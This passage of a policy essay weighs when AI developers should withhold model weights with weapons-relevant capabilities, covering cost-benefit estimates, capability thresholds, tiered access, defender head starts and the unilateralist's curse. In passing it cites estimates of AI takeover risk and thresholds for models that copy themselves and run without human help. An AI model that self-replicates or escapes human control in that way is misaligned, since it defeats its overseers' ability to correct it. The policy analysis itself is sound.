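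The answer for the bomb-designing AI is much less sensitive to the estimates. Publication would still fail the cost-benefit test if the benefits were ten times as large, or if there were only one attack a year. The answer depends on whether an easy recipe exists, which the thought experiment assumes. If a real model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the expected cost would fall to $1 billion a year and the same test would favour publication. The break-even chance is 1 in 20, but few people would accept that risk of losing ten cities a year, and most of those at risk would have no say.

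### Allowing for mistakes and for rivals

The simple rule does not account for nobody being able to recall published weights. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that tests of the ordinary model have missed something and its true chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year. The expected cost rises to about $1.1 billion a year, which is still well below the benefit, so the rule favours publishing immediately.

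The developer could instead host the model for six months and watch how people misuse it, at a cost of about $2 billion in lost net benefit. If the model really is dangerous, each year of publication does $95 billion more harm than good. A trial with an even chance of revealing the danger would therefore save about $480 million, on average, for every year before somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model. The trial would be well worth its cost if that took ten years, because it would save $4.8 billion, but not if a rival were going to publish after one year.

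So how soon rivals will publish a comparable model can determine whether a probably safe model should be released. For the bomb-designing AI, it only changes how much good withholding does. Keeping that model offline for a month would prevent about 83,000 deaths on average, even if a rival published an equally capable one the day after the month ended.

Estimates of how quickly rivals are catching up vary considerably. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could work independently about as well as GPT-5.5, which was generally available by mid-May. American government testers thought GLM-5.2 was closer overall to a model from the previous December. The first comparison implies a lag of a month or two, and the second about half a year. A developer should also be wary of the argument that someone else will publish anyway, because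 its rivals may be hurrying for the same reason.

Publication can also remove choices that governments might want later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the release of catastrophically dangerous models among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, along with the spread of hardware and better algorithms. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when the point of no return is near, and so recommends acting early, while the measures still impose fairly little burden.

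### What makes a capability a candidate for withholding

Few developers could estimate the numbers in the rule with any confidence, so a rougher method is to look for the properties that make the expected harm high. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence about each kind of weapon.

| Property | Nuclear | Biological | Hacking | Bomb from ordinary materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success could do enormous harm | High | High | Medium | High |
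| Knowledge is the main barrier | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Defences are weak | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Many people could use the help | Low | Medium | High | High |
| The help stays useful because nobody can recall it | High | High | Medium | High |

Help with nuclear weapons is rated low on "weak defences" because governments guard fissile material, although nothing protects a city from the explosion. Hacking is rated medium on "lasting usefulness" because attackers can't use a flaw once it has been repaired, whatever model they have.

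The ratings should be treated more like factors to multiply than scores to add. If hardly anyone can get fissile material, the expected number of nuclear attacks stays low however good the instructions are. Help with biological weapons has no factor close to zero, which makes it the strongest candidate for withholding. The ratings could change. Better screening of DNA orders would strengthen the defences against biological weapons, and much cheaper enrichment would make nuclear knowledge more dangerous.

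### Greenblatt's estimate for biological weapons

Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that publishing models with that ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them hosted behind good safeguards.

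Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very lethal pandemic. Greenblatt uses Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, as his example, and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies either an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics far worse than Covid. He calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are and whether early attacks inspire others.

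At $1 million to $10 million per death, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so the simple rule would be against release. But he thinks the people who worry most about AI taking over shouldn't campaign against such releases. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average. Open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these benefits probably save more lives than the pandemics would take.

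Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so on his figures a year of open release would do as much good as harm if it reduced that later risk by just one part in 16,000. If the later risk were 1,000 times smaller, open weights would have to remove a sixteenth of it, which is far less plausible. The argument therefore persuades mainly people who already expect a catastrophe.

One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit until they became dangerous too. Greenblatt himself says the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access.

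He doesn't recommend publishing these models either. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and would consider it aggressive for a company to do so without an impartial body's approval. He wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might make the risk two or three times smaller, and to press for stricter screening of DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk.

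Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He is somewhat less sure about a model that greatly accelerates research into new biological weapons, but thinks publishing it would probably be bad too. An AI that could discover an unknown kind of nuclear weapon would presumably be good enough at research to have at least one of these capabilities.

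### Fixed thresholds

A fixed capability threshold forbids publication, or requires stronger safeguards, once a model can do some specified thing. Developers can plan for it, and it is harder to manipulate than a calculation full of guesses. It works better if people know what the threshold is, which they can't if it depends on a classified test, like the American threshold for hacking ability described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*.

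*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments agree to ban publishing the weights of any model equivalent to an expert virologist. It argues that publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower's spies, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use it for a biological attack. For the same reason, it recommends that companies protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees but not attempt security that would keep out a superpower. Such security could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers the companies depend on.

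Deciding what counts as an expert virologist is hard. In 2025 Greenblatt noted that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, though their developers had released them without the stronger safeguards. He thought it plausible, but not likely, that such models had crossed their developers' own danger thresholds, and put the chance at perhaps 35 per cent for o3. Basing a threshold on that test could therefore rule out models that are probably below their developers' thresholds, and nobody has agreed on a better test.

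Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that recorded each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still there, and the chips could report their location and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. This would make it harder for a terrorist group to train a leading model, but would do less to stop it from using a published one. One set of chips can answer questions for any number of people, whereas every nuclear weapon needs its own kilograms of fissile material. Models of similar ability can also run on home computers after a year or so.

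Capability thresholds also leave out much of what the decision depends on. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls one "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if attackers can easily find a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can act on one faster than the other.

### Marginal risk for each group

Comparing a new model with what is already available takes account of substitutes, but the total risk can still rise gradually with each release. In making this comparison, Commey considers who gains. Governments and organised criminals may be able to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain important software often can't, so withholding a model may delay them longer than it delays the criminals.

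In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute for the AI at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). At Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the attackers have a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year and the defenders a 50 per cent chance. If both groups would find the AI equally useful, releasing it at the start therefore adds more to the defenders' expected abilities than to the attackers'.

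Opportunistic attackers, who would never have found a substitute, gain almost the full value of the model. Commey stresses that their misuse, together with irreversible losses, may outweigh the defenders' gains. Nearly all the danger from an AI that could explain how to build a nuclear weapon comes from such attackers.

### Tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want developers to open each model only as far as they can show is safe, rather than choose between open and closed. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded the safety thresholds but was valuable to science, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, much as the UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights.

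*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar range of access, from models that never leave the company to releases that include the weights, code and training data. The intermediate options can provide much of the benefit in the decision rule with a fraction of the downside.

Verified downloads are the weakest of these options. One careless or disloyal laboratory could put the file online, and the developer would then have no more control over it than if it had published the model itself. A sandbox suits dangerous models better because it keeps the weights in one place, though it requires money and staff. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may not be safe in any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

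### Delay for defenders

A delay can be useful even if publication is certain to follow. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest over software flaws in which a laboratory chooses when each side gets its new AI model. The attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write and test a repair, send it out and wait for people to install it. The attacker therefore has the shorter job whether both sides get the model on the same day or neither gets it. Giving it to the defender first can make up for the difference.

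Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders early access was the laboratory's best choice across the range of assumptions they tried. But they got their figures for how much AI helps each side from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

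μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year, a one-year delay works roughly 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, it works 11 per cent of the time, and a longer delay hardly helps.

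Cities would need far longer than two years to protect themselves against a nuclear weapon that anyone could build. Suppose they needed 30 years, and attackers needed about one year to find a substitute for the model. Even if the developer never published the model, the chance that cities would finish their defences in time would be about 3 per cent.

When Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each policy was best in some of them. Permanent control won in 18 per cent of the combinations, but that figure ranged from 8 to 32 per cent when Commey narrowed or widened the assumptions, so it doesn't measure how often real models need control. The comparison is more useful for showing where permanent control did best, which was where opportunistic misuse would be severe and sophisticated attackers would be slow to find a substitute. The first developer of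 an AI that could design a nuclear weapon would be in roughly that position.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Several developers may have similar models, and any of them can publish, so all these rules may be wrong to assume that one decision settles the matter. The decision then falls to the most optimistic developer, through the same unilateralist's curse that makes secrets hard to keep.

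Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish it has a 15 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that somebody publishes is

1 − 0.85^n

for *n* developers. That is 15 per cent for one developer, 56 per cent for five and 80 per cent for ten. Nobody has to be reckless, and every developer can be right 85 per cent of the time. If the five had to decide by majority vote, they would wrongly publish less than 3 per cent of the time.

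Real mistakes aren't independent, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 15 per cent. But developers also differ in their incentives and in how carefully they look. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?* describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba published models with similar abilities to another company's safety-tested release, within weeks of it, but without comparable evaluations.

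Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, the philosophers who named the curse, suggest that a developer who is alone in thinking a release safe should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is mistaken. That is good advice if the others held back for safety reasons. If a company keeps its weights private to make money, a developer of open-weight models has some excuse for ignoring that company's restraint. Developers would therefore need to tell one another why they were withholding a model, which is awkward for competitors and harder still between the United States and China.

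### Who should decide?

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) imagines that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and looks for the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. Co-author Stephen Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. He expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards. This forecast rules out little except a well-protected hosted model, but it implies that someone will have had a chance to prevent the attack before the attacker got access.

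The developer has the best chance of preventing a dangerous release, because it knows the model better than anyone else and can simply not upload the file. But it isn't impartial. Commey represents a company's interest as its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears, and for a catastrophe that share is tiny. A company responsible for $10 trillion of damage would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it. Developers also can't see classified information, so they may not recognise a dangerous nuclear answer.

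A distributor such as Hugging Face could refuse to host the file, which would make it harder to find. But a determined developer could share it in other ways.

Governments can forbid publication, and some have the classified information needed to judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons. But they lack authority over foreign developers. They also often lack the expertise and consistency to use the authority they have well, as the American government showed when it shut off Fable 5 over a minor jailbreak. A government might also want the dangerous capability for itself. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found that only a few regulatory regimes were beginning to turn risk management practices into legal requirements.

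Outside evaluators can compare models from many companies by the same standard. Özcan and colleagues want government-backed AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, and suggest that a developer could present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its model is safe enough to release openly. The evaluators' main weakness is that they can't stop a developer from releasing a model. British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its release, and the company published the weights on schedule. To assess nuclear risks, evaluators also need access to classified information. Özcan and colleagues propose pairing the institutes with security agencies so that this information can shape the tests without becoming public.

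An international body could in principle cover every developer, but none has the power to. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project, *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), on whether existing arms control and export rules fit AI. The institute planned to look closely at gaps in compliance, law enforcement and jurisdiction. Lopez Conte wrote in UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (November 2026) that policy had not yet kept pace with the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors.

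The IAEA is only a partial model for such a body, because its inspectors can keep track of uranium by weighing it, which is impossible with copied files. But an agreement on AI wouldn't have to track copies if it bound the fairly small number of companies able to train a leading model before they published one. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rival powers could agree on this out of self-interest, since none of them gains if terrorists get biological weapons. They point out that the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. They also want to draw on the Biological Weapons Convention, though that treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

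Each of these bodies lacks something the others have, but requiring approval from all of them would create the opposite of the unilateralist's curse, because any one of them could block a beneficial release. If four bodies each had a 15 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, they would block almost half of all such releases. For models like today's, it would be better for evaluators to measure the risk and for one accountable authority to decide, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Requiring everyone's approval makes sense only where a wrong release would be far worse than a wrong refusal, as it would be for an AI that could design a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials.
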